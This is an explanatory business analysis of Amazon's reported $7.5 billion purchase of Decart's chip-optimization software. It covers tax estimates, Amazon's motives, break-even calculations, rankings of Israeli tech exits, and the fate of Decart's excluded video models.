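### The tax estimates

Globes estimates that the founders could owe up to NIS 5.5 billion in tax, based on the maximum capital gains rate of 30% and a surtax of up to 5%. At the combined rate of 35%, the tax on $4.8 billion is $1.68 billion, or NIS 5.5 billion at about 3.3 shekels to the dollar.

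Shahaf and Lior expect the state to collect about NIS 6 billion and stress that the final sum depends on many variables. Their figure covers the whole sale, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with Globes' figure for the founders. Israel usually taxes employees' gains on shares at 25% if the employees have held the shares long enough. On $450 million, that tax would be $113 million, or about NIS 0.4 billion. Adding this to Globes' figure gives NIS 5.9 billion. Foreign investors in Israeli startups are generally exempt from Israeli tax when they sell their shares, so they might add little to the total.

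Globes' estimate treats the founders as people selling shares. If Decart sells the software and then distributes the money, the usual rules tax it twice. Decart would first pay company tax, normally 23%, on its gain. The founders would then pay up to 35% on their dividends:

founders' part before tax: $4.8 billion

company tax at 23%: $1.10 billion, leaving $3.70 billion

founders' tax at 35%: $1.29 billion, leaving $2.40 billion

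In a share sale, the founders would keep $3.12 billion, about $720 million more than in a sale by the company. In a sale by the company, the investors would also bear their part of the company tax, and the total tax on the deal could be well above NIS 6 billion. This is the worst case, because Israel offers lower company tax to some technology businesses, and advisers can often arrange a deal to avoid the second layer of tax. A difference this large might explain why the two sides spent time changing the legal structure, but no report gives that as the reason.

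If the tax authority treats part of the retention money as salary, the tax rate on that part could be as high as 50%. The founders would then owe up to $150 million more on each $1 billion than if it were taxed as a capital gain.

Payment in shares could change how much tax the founders owe and when they owe it. Globes says they would owe tax on any Amazon shares only when they sold them, which requires a postponement of the kind that Racheli Guz-Lavi, the tax lawyer, described during the Anthropic talks. A founder who received $1 billion in shares would owe $350 million at today's price, but $525 million if he sold after a 50% rise. The state is unlikely to receive all the tax soon in any case, because the payments are spread over five years.

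### Why Amazon wants the technology

Amazon said in its announcement that it was buying Decart to advance its own chips and optimize inference for its customers. Dina reports that Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's work on AI models, custom chips and quantum computing, said progress in AI begins with using each chip more fully. Xinhua adds that AWS customers should be able to train their models faster and run them at lower cost.

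Amazon pays for chips, buildings and electricity whether or not the chips are doing useful work. If software raises utilization from 40% to 44%, Amazon can serve the same inference requests with 9% fewer chips, or sell the spare capacity. Globes expects Amazon to use Decart's technology on Trainium and on Inferentia, Amazon's chip line for inference.

Making Trainium easier to adopt could be worth more. Amazon (2025) says customers including Anthropic and the Japanese office equipment maker Ricoh have cut their training and inference costs by up to 50% with Trainium. But a company that would need many months to move its code from Nvidia's chips won't switch for a lower price alone, and DOS is meant to shorten the move.

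Peddie points out that Amazon plans to sell Trainium outside its own data centres, which makes ease of use more important. When a customer rents Trainium from AWS, Amazon runs the machines and can tune or repair them. A company that installs the chips in its own building has to do more of that work, and its engineers probably know Nvidia's tools much better than Amazon's. Amazon (2026) listed continued growth in its chip business among its first-quarter highlights.

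For these reasons alone, Amazon could have kept licensing DOS under its existing commercial agreement with Decart. Buying the company also lets Amazon consult Decart's engineers on future Trainium chips before the designs are final, and direct their work towards its own hardware instead of Nvidia's and Google's. It keeps the team away from Nvidia, too, which had tried to buy Decart that summer. This last reason could justify paying more than the software would earn on its own, though Amazon hasn't cited it.

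### What would repay $7.5 billion

The break-even saving is simple to calculate:

saving needed = $7.5 billion ÷ (yearly spending affected × number of years)

The table shows a range because it is hard to tell how much spending the software affects. In February 2026, Amazon told investors it expected to spend about $200 billion on capital investment that year. That figure covers the whole company, including warehouses, robots and satellites, and Amazon doesn't report its AI spending separately.

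| Yearly spending affected | Saving needed to repay in 1 year | In 3 years | In 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 37.5% | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| $50 billion | 15% | 5% | 3% |
| $100 billion | 7.5% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| $200 billion | 3.75% | 1.25% | 0.75% |

The bottom row, which makes the purchase look very easy to justify, is unrealistic because Decart's software can't make a warehouse or a satellite cheaper, and Amazon buys many Nvidia chips for customers who run their own code on them. The top row is a more cautious test, in which the software improves only $20 billion of spending a year, mostly on Trainium systems.

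Even then, Amazon would need a saving of only 7.5% to recover the price in five years. If existing work ran at 40% utilization, raising that to a little over 43% would be enough. Decart and Amazon both say that Lucy exceeds 80% utilization on Trainium3, so the target seems modest, although one carefully tuned video model is a poor guide to thousands of different customer programs. Later savings are also worth less, and if money loses 10% of its value with each year of delay, the required saving rises to about 10%.

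Amazon could also recover the money by selling more Trainium capacity. If it made 30 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, it would need $25 billion of extra sales, or $5 billion a year for five years. Only sales that resulted from Decart's work would count, and those would be hard to separate from sales that resulted from better chips or lower prices.

The purchase is much harder to justify by Decart's own business. In October, Bishop (2026) noted in *Why Amazon might pay billions for Decart, a 3-year-old AI startup* that Decart hadn't disclosed its revenue. Calcalist put it at several tens of millions of dollars a year. If that means about $50 million, the price is 150 times annual revenue. Decart has roughly 100 employees, so the price is also about $75 million per employee. Amazon can't expect to recover the price from existing DOS customers, so the deal depends almost entirely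 on what the team can do inside Amazon.

The savings in the table count only if Amazon would not have made them without Decart. Annapurna's engineers already tune software for Trainium, large customers such as Anthropic write some of their own code, and AI agents are getting better at the same work. If those efforts would have raised utilization from 40% to 43% within a year or two anyway, Decart would have to raise it well above 43% to earn back its price. But if Decart's team achieved the same improvement just one year earlier, across $100 billion of spending, Amazon would save about 7% that year, or $7 billion.

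## Where the sale ranks among Israeli technology exits

At the reported price of $7.5 billion, Amazon's agreed purchase of Decart is the fifth-largest acquisition in Israeli technology. The price is 3% below that of the fourth-largest, in which the American software maker ServiceNow agreed in December 2025 to buy Armis, a cybersecurity company.

The table is based on *Wiz leads the way*, a ranking by announced price from CTech, Calcalist's English-language site. The ranking doesn't include Decart. Each company's age is counted from its founding year to the announcement of its deal.

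| Company and field | Buyer | Announced | Closed | Price | Age | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiz, cloud security | Google | 2025 | 2026 | $32 billion | 5 | 1,800 |
| CyberArk, identity security | Palo Alto Networks | 2025 | 2026 | $25 billion | 26 | nearly 4,000 |
| Mobileye, driver assistance | Intel | 2017 | 2017 | $15.3 billion | 18 | 600–700 |
| Armis, device security | ServiceNow | 2025 | 2026 | $7.75 billion | 10 | 950 |
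| **Decart, AI chip software** | **Amazon** | **2026** | **not closed** | **$7.5 billion (reported)** | **3** | **about 100** |
| Mellanox, data centre networking | Nvidia | 2019 | 2020 | $6.9 billion | 20 | over 2,000 |
| Varonis, data security | Proofpoint | 2026 | expected 2027 | $6.3 billion | 22 | over 2,000 |

The staff figure for Wiz comes from Ynetnews' *Google parent company to acquire Wiz for $32 billion*, and the staff figures for CyberArk and Armis come from CTech. The figures for Mobileye, Mellanox and Varonis are less precise. Chambers' legal guide *Corporate M and A 2026* (2026) says the CyberArk deal closed in February 2026.

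Next on CTech's list is NDS, a maker of encryption for pay television that Cisco bought for $5 billion in 2012. Chromatis Networks, sold in 2000, and Mercury Interactive, sold in 2006, follow at $4.5 billion each. Melio, a payments company, completes the top ten at $3 billion.

### How the rank changes with the rules

| What counts | Decart's place |
|---|---|
| Signed deals, at the price in press reports | 5th |
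| The same, if the true price is above $7.75 billion | 4th |
| Only prices that the buyer or seller has confirmed | unranked |
| Only closed deals | unranked until closing |
| Prices adjusted for US inflation | about 7th |
| Only purchases of whole companies | unranked |
| Only money that doesn't depend on later conditions | between 5th and about 10th |

Amazon has never given a price, so Decart has no place in a ranking by announced value. Globes reports that the price is "more than" $7.5 billion, and at $7.75 billion Decart would tie with Armis for fourth place. If the price is "up to" $7.5 billion, as The Yeshiva World reports, Decart would rank below Armis.

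Adjusting for inflation changes the order more, putting Mellanox and Chromatis ahead of Decart. US consumer prices have risen by roughly 30% since 2019, so Mellanox's price is about $9 billion in today's money. They have risen by about 90% since 2000, so Chromatis's is around $8.6 billion. NDS and Mercury Interactive each come to a little over $7 billion, close enough to Decart that a different price index could put them ahead too.

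The ranking also depends on what counts as a technology company. ISRAEL21c's *The 15 biggest acquisitions in Israeli history* (2025) placed Frutarom, a maker of flavourings and fragrances, third. An American competitor agreed to buy Frutarom for about $7.1 billion in 2018, which would rank it just behind Decart by original price and ahead after adjusting for inflation. The same list leaves Mellanox out of its top eight, although Mellanox sold for more than fourth-placed NDS.

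Whether to count an asset purchase is partly a matter of judgment. CTech's *Full list of Israeli startup M&As in 2026* (2026) includes the Decart agreement among the year's acquisitions. Leaving it out would be odd, since Amazon is paying more for part of Decart than Nvidia paid for all of Mellanox. Fifth place is arguably too low. ServiceNow paid $7.75 billion for all of Armis, whereas Decart's shareholders keep the AI models and any unspent cash. If those are worth more than $250 million, Decart as a whole was worth more than Armis.

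Rankings usually include deferred pay. CTech lists Melio at $3 billion, although it reported at the time that shareholders would receive $2.5 billion upfront and $500 million in contingent payments over three years, mainly to keep Melio's 600 employees. Under the same convention, Decart is ranked by its full price. If deferred pay is excluded, Decart's rank depends on the unpublished terms. Calcalist's figures suggest that less than $500 million is tied to performance, which would still put Decart narrowly ahead of Mellanox. If half the price depended on the founders staying or on meeting targets, the remaining $3.75 billion would put Decart tenth, between Mercury Interactive and Melio.

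### Speed and price per employee

Decart stands out much more for its size and age than for its price.

| Company | Price per employee | Price per year since founding |
|---|---|---|
| Decart | $75 million | $2.3 billion |
| Mobileye | $22–26 million | $0.9 billion |
| Wiz | $18 million | $6.4 billion |
| Armis | $8 million | $0.8 billion |
| CyberArk | $6 million | $1.0 billion |

The price per employee is about three times Mobileye's and four times Wiz's, assuming Decart has about 100 employees. Globes' English report on the announcement mentions "hundreds of employees", but Gilad's figure of about 100 is more likely to be right because it fits the paper's own count in August. Even with 300 employees, the price would be $25 million per employee, about the same as Mobileye's.

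The twelvefold difference in price per employee reflects the companies' different staffing needs, not the relative worth of their engineers. CyberArk sells security software to thousands of organizations and needs people to market, install and support it. Amazon wants Decart's software mainly for its own chips, so it is paying for a small engineering team without a mature software company's sales force.

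Decart agreed to its sale just over three years after it was registered. Wiz gained value much faster, as it was only two years older when Google agreed to pay more than four times as much for it. Chromatis was only two or three years old when Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment, bought it at the height of the dot-com boom. Lucent closed the business the following year, which suggests that a high price for a very young company can reflect the market at the time as much as the technology.

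Much smaller startups have sold even sooner. CTech's *Cybersecurity, defense and chips*, a review of the first half of 2026, lists Koi, which Palo Alto Networks bought for $400 million a year after its founding, and Genie Security, which sold for $50 million after five months. CTech sees these deals as a sign that large companies now buy promising AI technology long before it matures. Decart fits that pattern, though its agreed price is nearly 20 times Koi's.

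### Other sales of chips and AI infrastructure

Most of the largest sales of Israeli technology companies have been in cybersecurity. Among Israeli companies that supply the hardware and software AI runs on, only Mellanox sold for a price close to Decart's. But Mellanox was a listed company whose networking equipment brought in more than $1 billion a year, many times Decart's estimated revenue.

Habana Labs is a closer match in age. Intel bought this designer of AI chips for $2 billion in 2019, three years after its founding, hoping to compete with Nvidia. According to CTech's ranking, Intel struggled to make use of Habana and later gave up on keeping it as an independent AI brand. Amazon did better with Annapurna Labs, the designer of Trainium, which it bought for $350 million, or $375 million according to Globes. Annapurna is also the unit through which Amazon is acquiring Decart's technology.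 Both buyers got capable chip engineers, but one difference is that Amazon's own cloud business could use Annapurna's chips by the hundred thousand, whereas Intel had to persuade other companies to buy Habana's. Decart's software will also have a customer inside Amazon, which improves its chances. But Amazon is paying at least 20 times what it paid for Annapurna, so a success on the same scale would bring a much lower return.

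Run:ai, which Nvidia agreed to buy in 2024 for a reported sum of about $700 million, is the closest to Decart in purpose. Its software divides a pool of GPUs among many users and jobs so that fewer chips sit idle. Decart's software makes each job run faster, and a data centre could use both. Regulators investigated the purchase for eight months before Nvidia could close it. CTech reported that the delay brought Run:ai's founders and employees an extra $200 million, because Nvidia had tied their retention bonuses to its shares, which rose in the meantime. A long review could also raise or lower the value of what Decart's sellers receive, if their contract promises a fixed number of Amazon shares.

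Buyers also sought this kind of technology in several smaller deals in 2026. Credo agreed to pay up to $1.3 billion for DustPhotonics, whose optical chips move data between AI processors, and Molex agreed to pay $430 million for Teramount, which works on similar connections. In October, a 17-employee startup founded by former executives of the Israeli company Granulate found a buyer for software that reduces idle GPU capacity when demand changes. But demand for AI chips didn't guarantee a good sale. Hailo, an Israeli AI chip maker that had raised $340 million, went through layoffs, emergency financing and a failed stock market merger before an American chip company bought it in July for an undisclosed sum.

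### Was 2026 a record year?

On 7 December 2026 the Israel Innovation Authority, the government agency that funds and monitors the technology industry, published an analysis that valued the year's exits at about $33 billion, based on data from the research firm IVC. That total includes Decart and Zenity, a security company that the American firm F5 is buying for about $900 million. Neither deal has closed, and without them the total is $24.7 billion.

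Ynet's Hebrew article *Exits in the Tens of Billions* (2026) and Xinhua's *Israeli hi-tech exits reach 24.4 bln USD in Q1-Q3* (2026) correctly ranked 2026 as the second-highest year of the past decade for Israeli technology exits, after 2025. The Jerusalem Post's *Exit celebration*, covering the same analysis, reported that the industry would finish 2026 with "another record", but its own figure of about $77 billion for 2025 supports the second-place ranking. The Israel Innovation Authority's annual report in May had put 2025 even higher, at about $84 billion.

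The Jerusalem Post partly justifies the word "record" by excluding the largest deals. It says that without "the Wiz deals", the 2025 total falls to about $20 billion, less than the $24.7 billion for 2026. But subtracting Wiz alone from $77 billion leaves $45 billion, and reaching $20 billion requires also subtracting the $25 billion sale of CyberArk. The comparison therefore excludes $57 billion from 2025 and only $8.4 billion from 2026.

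Armis probably accounts for the gap between $77 billion and $84 billion, though the coverage doesn't explain the change. In May the Authority counted $18.5 billion of ordinary acquisitions and $1.6 billion of stock market listings for 2025, then added the Wiz, CyberArk and Armis deals, which were announced that year but completed in 2026. Without Armis, the total is $77.1 billion. If the Authority has since moved Armis to 2026, it makes up almost a third of the $24.7 billion, and the other 2026 exits were worth less than the 2025 exits excluding Wiz and CyberArk.

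Varonis also seems to be missing from the 2026 total. Exits had reached $24.4 billion by the end of September, according to Xinhua, so the $24.7 billion total includes only $300 million of other deals since then. Varonis agreed to its $6.3 billion sale in October. The Authority may have left it out because the deal won't close until 2027, but the Decart and Zenity deals haven't closed either. It may instead regard Varonis as an American company because its headquarters are in the United States. Adding Varonis would raise the 2026 total to about $39 billion, still far below 2025.

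Other counts use different rules. VC Cafe's *2025 was a banner year for Israeli startup exits*, a post on an investor's blog, cites the accounting firm PwC's 2025 total of $89.8 billion, which includes sales of companies that had already exited. 2026 is not ahead of 2025 in any published count.

### Slower growth in new investment

The Authority was more worried about the money going into companies. It expects them to raise $17.4 billion in 2026, up 11%, after growth of 28% in 2024 and 38% in 2025. That would be nearly double the 2023 total but about 40% below the 2021 peak of $29 billion. The Authority fears that Israel will fall behind in fields that need a lot of capital, such as AI and quantum computing.

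Late reporting may explain part of the slowdown. In May the Authority put the money raised in 2025 at $14.6 billion and warned that its recent quarterly figures would probably rise, perhaps significantly, as more deals came to light. Growth of 11% to $17.4 billion implies that the 2025 figure has since risen by 7%, to about $15.7 billion. A similar revision for 2026 would lift this year's growth to about 19%, still slower than in either of the two previous years.

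The forecast also assumes that the last quarter will match the average of the first three. A separate report by Poalim Tech and Dealigence, described in Ynetnews' *Israeli tech sees bigger funding rounds, fewer deals*, found that startups raised $8.6 billion in the first half of 2026, about 45% more than a year earlier, in about 35% fewer rounds. The two sources' growth rates aren't directly comparable because their counting methods differ. But the second report shows how a few large rounds, such as Decart's $300 million in May, can increase total funding while fewer companies receive any.

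### The argument over selling early

Israelis have long argued about whether the country sells its best technology companies too soon. Supporters of such sales usually start with the tax revenue, which Shahaf and Lior estimate at about NIS 6 billion for Decart. Globes reports that Decart's founders' share of the tax is roughly half of what the four Wiz founders paid, which would mean the Wiz founders paid about NIS 11 billion.

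A company of Decart's size would need a very long time to pay NIS 6 billion in taxes if it stayed independent. According to JNS's *Israeli high-tech sector registers soaring capital, export records*, an Israeli technology worker produced about NIS 827,000 of output in 2025. If Decart had grown to 1,000 employees in Israel, as many as CyberArk has there, and the state collected a third of their output in taxes, the state would receive about NIS 276 million a year and need nearly 22 years to collect NIS 6 billion.

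This comparison makes the early sale look too good, because the founders would also have paid tax if they had sold later, perhaps on a higher price. Wiz turned down $23 billion from Google in July 2024 and agreed to $32 billion eight months later. Its chief executive, Assaf Rappaport, told Fortune that refusing the first offer was "one of the toughest decisions a founder can make". Wiz had been preparing for a stock market listing, which very few Israeli founders have achieved, according to Fortune.

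Wiz is the famous case because waiting worked, but Globes' *IVC-LeumiTech* (2026) reports that many Israeli startups sold in 2025 for less than they had raised from investors. Decart risked the same outcome because other companies and AI agents were getting better at the work its software does, so its owners had a good reason to take a high price while they could get one.

The second argument for sales is that people who have built and sold one company go on to build others. In the chip industry, Avigdor Willenz founded Galileo, which Marvell bought in 2001 for $2.7 billion, then helped found Annapurna and backed Habana as its chairman. Rappaport and his partners sold an earlier security company, Adallom, to Microsoft before they founded Wiz. Rappaport now runs an investment fund called Stardust with Merav Bahat, who founded the security company Dazz. Its investments include an AI laboratory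 valued at $1 billion in its seed round, according to Zehorai (2026), in Forbes Israel's Hebrew article *The Portfolio Revealed*. Bahat told Forbes that capital is plentiful and that the fund's real contribution is its people. Decart's founders can't follow this path until their five years at Amazon end, though their employees and investors may be free to do so sooner.

Critics reply that the buyer gets the long-term profits. Annapurna is their best example, even though Globes calls it a success story. Israel kept the engineering jobs and collected tax on a sale of less than $400 million, while Amazon owns the chips that now support a large part of its AI business. But Annapurna grew so large partly because Amazon was a guaranteed customer. On its own, it would have had to compete for that business and might have ended up like Hailo.

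Intellectual property is harder to recover than people. Amazon will own DOS outright and decide which chips it supports and who may use it. Software that Amazon builds into Trainium is much less likely to return to the market as an Israeli company than Mobileye was. Mobileye remained a distinct company under Intel, which relisted its shares in 2022, and in January 2026 it agreed to buy the Israeli robot maker Mentee Robotics for $900 million.

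The Authority found that Israeli companies made 49% of the purchases of Israeli technology companies in 2025, by number of deals, up from 32% in the previous two years. Foreign buyers still made all the largest purchases.

Some critics point to signs that the industry is moving abroad. Israel Innovation Authority's *Israeli High-Tech Annual Report Demonstrates Strength* (2026) reported a fall in research and development staff alongside the record exits of 2025. JNS adds that this was the first fall in a decade, and that the share of senior employees based in Israel had fallen by roughly 9.6% by March 2026. These figures are worrying, but they are weak evidence against sales to foreign buyers. The report describes Israeli companies expanding abroad, which independent companies also do, and the war gave employees other reasons to leave. A foreign buyer can also add jobs in Israel. Ynetnews'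 *The historic exit of Wiz* predicted that Google would enlarge Wiz's workforce and make Israel a centre for its security work.

Alon Stopel, who chairs the Innovation Authority, takes neither side. At a Globes conference on 1 December, he said the industry needed long-term investment and called its employment figures a warning sign, especially for junior workers (Globes, *Israeli High-Tech Doesn't Need Compliments*, 2026, in Hebrew). A week later he said today's exits came from investments made years ago. Decart's first investment came in 2023, the industry's worst year for fundraising since the 2021 peak. The number of new companies has risen slightly, from 743 in 2023 to an expected 775 in 2025, but investors made only 301 investments of up to $10 million that year, the fewest in a decade.

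## What happens to the models and the company Amazon did not buy

If Amazon completes the deal as reported, Decart will still exist and own its video models, but most or all of the people who built them will work for Amazon.

### What the deal leaves out

Dina reports that the claim that Amazon isn't buying the models comes from one unnamed person who spoke to Bloomberg. Deutscher presents it as fact and names Lucy 2.5 and Oasis 3 as the newest models outside the deal. Huxiu says Amazon bought nearly all of Decart's main products and mentions only Oasis as left out, which would mean Lucy goes to Amazon. Deutscher is more likely to be right, because Bloomberg's source spoke of the AI models in general and Amazon named only the technology behind DOS.

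Neither Deutscher nor i24NEWS's *Amazon buys Decart's chip optimization technology for $7.5 billion* (2026) mentions what happens to Decart's name, customer contracts, computing contracts or cash.

| | What is known | What is open |
|---|---|---|
| Lucy and Oasis | Amazon isn't buying them, according to Bloomberg's source | who will run and develop them |
| The Decart name | it is part of the name of the software Amazon is buying | who may use it after closing |
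| Developer platform | in October Decart was still inviting developers to sign up | how long the service will run |
| Cogito, the hosted language models | the models are open, and DOS makes them fast | whether Decart can still offer the service |
| Rented computing | it has cost tens of millions of dollars, according to Globes | how long the contracts last and who will pay |
| Cash | Decart has raised more than $450 million, according to i24NEWS | how much remains |
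| Staff | Amazon is hiring researchers and engineers | what happens to everyone else |

Until the sale closes, Decart still owns all its assets and employs all its staff, so the services can continue. After that, customers will need to know who is responsible for the services. Some customers reach Lucy through Amazon. In May, according to IntelliNews' *Israel's Decart secures $300mn in funding following Nvidia and Amazon deals*, Decart was selling models to businesses through their existing cloud providers, and a new agreement with Amazon was going to bring in more of these businesses. Amazon could keep offering Lucy without owning it, but only if somebody at Decart still maintained it.

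Decart was also working with Comcast, the American cable company, to place Nvidia chips close to Comcast's customers so that AI video could respond in under 35 milliseconds. A project like this needs engineers from both companies, and Amazon is hiring Decart's engineers.

The company should have plenty of cash. Leitersdorf said it had spent less than $10 million by August 2025. If so, and if all of the money raised went to the company rather than to existing shareholders, the May round brought its cash to about $443 million, before counting any spending after August 2025. Even if Decart has spent $100 million more than it earned since then, it would have more than $340 million left.

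It is harder to tell how many people will remain. Some of the 106 employees Globes counted in August work in sales and administration, so Amazon's phrase "researchers and engineers" doesn't cover them. CTech's *Decart*, a page collecting its stories on the company, shows that Decart had hired managers besides the founders, including Noy Levinson, a former Amazon executive who joined in November 2025 to run strategy and business. Levinson would be an obvious candidate to lead the remaining company, but could just as easily return to Amazon.

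### Does the exclusion show that world models are worth little?

Huxiu argues that it does, at least for one type of world model. World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, agreed in September 2026 to sell itself to AMD for $8.2 billion. Two months later, Amazon agreed to pay almost as much for Decart in a deal that excluded Oasis, the product Huxiu thought most likely to raise the price.

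Huxiu describes two kinds of world model. "Explicit" models generate a scene that a person can see, and Huxiu puts both World Labs and Decart in this group. The others predict in a compressed internal form without drawing the scene. AMI, founded by Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, works on these. Huxiu thinks the sale of World Labs limited what explicit models could be worth, so Decart's owners lowered their hopes for Oasis and accepted Amazon's offer for DOS.

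Decart was already negotiating its sale in August, before the World Labs deal, so that deal can't explain why the owners wanted to sell. At most, it could explain why they later accepted an offer that excluded the models.

The $8.2 billion price is about twice investors' May valuation of the whole of Decart, including DOS, so it is also poor evidence of low value. Investors were still willing to pay for world models. Huxiu itself reports that World Labs and AMI each raised $1 billion in the first half of 2026, and that two younger companies, General Intuition and Embo, each raised at least $100 million in the second half.

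But the World Labs price doesn't show that Oasis is valuable either. AMD bought World Labs' technology together with the people who built it, and Li became AMD's chief scientist. Anyone who bought Oasis now would not get its research team. Oasis also lacks the consistent 3D geometry of World Labs' models.

The models' exclusion from the sale is, by itself, weak evidence about their value. If they were worth nothing to anyone, Decart could have included them for free. Amazon may have left them out because they would cost money to run, or because Decart's owners wanted more for them than Amazon would pay.

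The revenue reports are better evidence that Decart's own models were a weak business. In August, Globes wrote that the models had struggled to earn stable revenue, that Decart kept changing products as a result, and that most of its income came from the chip software. Calcalist said that Decart hadn't settled on a clear business model and had focused heavily on individual projects. Neither paper published Decart's accounts, but the company moved from a game to a camera filter to driving simulation in less than two years, which fits both descriptions.

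### Other reasons Amazon might not want the models

Strategic fit is the best-supported explanation for what Amazon left out. Amazon is buying through its chip arm, Annapurna, according to Globes, and a chip designer has little reason to run a video service for advertisers and streamers.

The fit is less obviously bad for Amazon as a whole, which uses robots throughout its warehouses. Globes wrote in August that Decart's models were especially effective in robotics and could help Anthropic enter that market, which suggests they could be useful to Amazon too. Doan and colleagues also described world models as part of the business Anthropic was considering, though their source mentioned only the benefit of the chip software.

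Amazon may have left the models out so that most of the legal risk over their training data would stay with Decart, but this is speculation. The first Oasis imitated Minecraft, which belongs to Microsoft, and a copyright owner has more to gain from suing Amazon than from suing a startup. The argument is weaker for Oasis 3, which uses driving data that Nvidia released openly. It also doesn't explain why Amazon was willing to sell Lucy through its own cloud.

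Antitrust is a less convincing reason. Raines, in *Amazon acquires AI startup one employee at a time*, argued that Amazon had hired the people who ran a startup because regulators probably wouldn't have let it buy the company. He compared this to Microsoft's deal with the chatbot company Inflection. But Amazon has said that the Decart deal needs regulatory clearance, so it hasn't avoided a review by leaving out the models. DOS is also more likely than the models to worry a regulator, because it now helps customers run AI on chips from Nvidia and Google, and Amazon competes with both.

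### Models without their makers

A few competent engineers can keep a finished model running on rented chips after its makers leave, but improving it is much harder. The new owner would need people who understand how Decart prepared its training data, which experiments failed, and how it kept long videos from degrading. Some of this knowledge is in the code and documents, but much of it is probably only in the researchers' heads.

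A model that nobody improves would soon fall behind in a field where Decart itself released three versions of Lucy in seven months.

Lucy and Oasis also run on DOS, so once the sale closes, Decart will need a licence from Amazon to keep using that code, or will have to replace it. Neither Deutscher nor i24NEWS mentions a licence, though the sale contract could easily include one.

Without it, Lucy might no longer run in real time. If ordinary software took twice as long to process each frame, the rate would drop from 30 frames a second to 15, and serving the same number of viewers would take about twice as many chips. Renting more chips would let Decart serve more people, but it wouldn't automatically make each person's video faster.

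Decart has enough money to hire again. Employing 30 people at $500,000 a year each, including overheads, and spending $30 million a year on computing would cost $45 million a year. At that rate, $340 million would last more than seven years without revenue. Persuading good researchers to join would be harder, because AMI, General Intuition and others can offer them a growing company, while Decart would be asking them to continue the work of a team that had just left.

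The founders would also be in an awkward position, because they would still control Decart, with about 64% of the shares, while working full time for Amazon. A new chief executive would therefore answer to owners who would get most of their future pay from Amazon.

### Earlier deals that left a company behind

Several AI companies have gone through similar deals since 2024. Most of the outcomes described here are from the first months after each deal, and some may have changed by late 2026.

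In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff, and paid a reported $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection kept the models and its chatbot, Pi. Sean White, a former Mozilla executive, became chief executive, and under him the company stopped competing to build the most advanced models and began selling AI tools to businesses.

Adept was building AI agents that could operate office software. In June 2024 Amazon hired its chief executive, other founders and most of the team, and licensed its technology. The head of engineering, Zach Brock, took charge of the remaining company, which planned to build agents with its existing models instead of raising more money to train larger ones.

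Amazon's deal with the robotics company Covariant followed two months later. Covariant's former chief operating officer took over the company and continued to serve existing customers, according to *Amazon Boosted by Covariant*. The founders' work at Amazon extended beyond warehouse robots. In December 2025, Amazon CEO Andy Jassy wrote that Covariant co-founder Pieter Abbeel was well suited to advance Amazon's AI research, as Fortune's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad* (2025) reports.

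**Windsurf and Google.** In July 2025 Google paid a reported $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, the maker of a code editor, and to hire its chief executive and some of its researchers. Most employees stayed at Windsurf, and Jeff Wang, the head of business, became interim chief executive. Within days he agreed to sell the company to Cognition, another AI coding company, which kept the product going.

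In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to license the technology of the AI chip maker Groq and hire its founder, president and other staff, for a reported $20 billion. Groq's finance chief, Simon Edwards, became chief executive, and the company said its cloud service would continue without interruption.

The companies with the easiest transition had a product that customers already used and that the remaining staff could run. Windsurf, the clearest case, had hundreds of business customers and a sales team. Its editor could use models from other companies, so it didn't need to replace all its researchers at once. Groq had chips running in data centres, and Covariant had software working in warehouses. Inflection and Adept had put most of their effort into building their own models, and both gave up their original plans.

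Decart looks more like Inflection and Adept. Its models are its main remaining product, they need constant research, and it hasn't disclosed how many customers pay for them. It is also at a disadvantage to all five companies because Amazon is buying DOS outright. In their deals the buyer took a licence, so the company could go on using its own technology.

### What Decart could do next

On paper, the simplest course is for Decart to continue under new managers, since it already owns the models and has the money to run them. But in his statement on the deal, quoted by i24NEWS, Leitersdorf says that joining Amazon lets "our team" pursue its mission faster than it could alone. That sounds as if he is taking the work with him, and he doesn't mention a second team carrying on without him.

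Selling the models would deal with the shortage of people, because a larger company could assign its own researchers to them. Judging only from the list of investors in May, likely candidates include Adobe, which makes video editing software, eBay, which could use virtual fitting rooms, and Toyota, which could use simulated roads. Their venture arms already know Decart, but a venture investment doesn't mean the parent company would make an offer. Any buyer would also want a licence to the parts of DOS that the models need.

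Decart could also keep the models and license them. Amazon would be the most practical customer, since it will employ the people who understand them and already sells Lucy through Bedrock. A licence would let Amazon use the models without taking over Decart's old contracts. Decart would earn some income with very few staff, but the models would gradually lose value unless the licence also paid for improvements.

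Decart has released a model openly before, publishing the code and weights of a small version of Oasis in 2024. Releasing Lucy the same way would let customers run it themselves and keep the researchers' work in use. But Decart couldn't then sell the models for much, and it would need Amazon's agreement to include the code that makes them fast.

Closing the company would take the least effort. The owners could end the contracts, pay the remaining bills and divide the cash, and they have little financial reason to try anything harder. If someone paid $100 million for the models, the three founders would share about $64 million before tax, compared with the $4.8 billion they expect from Amazon. The investors would also earn far more from Amazon's payment than from any likely sale of the models.

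A quick sale or licence seems the best result for customers and is more realistic than rebuilding the research team. If neither happens before the engineers leave, Decart will probably run the models for a while without improving them and then shut them down.
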